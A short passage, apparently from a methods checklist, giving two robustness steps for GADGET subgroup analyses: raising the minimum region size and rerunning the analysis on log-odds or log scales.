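4. **Leave out the smallest regions.** *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) recommends this for subgroups in which a clinical model predicts poorly, because estimates from small subgroups are often hard to reproduce. For GADGET, raise the minimum region size and see whether the main pattern remains.

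5. **Change the scale.** Run GADGET on log-odds as well as probabilities, or on the logarithm of a positive prediction. If a cut appears on only one scale, report it together with that scale.
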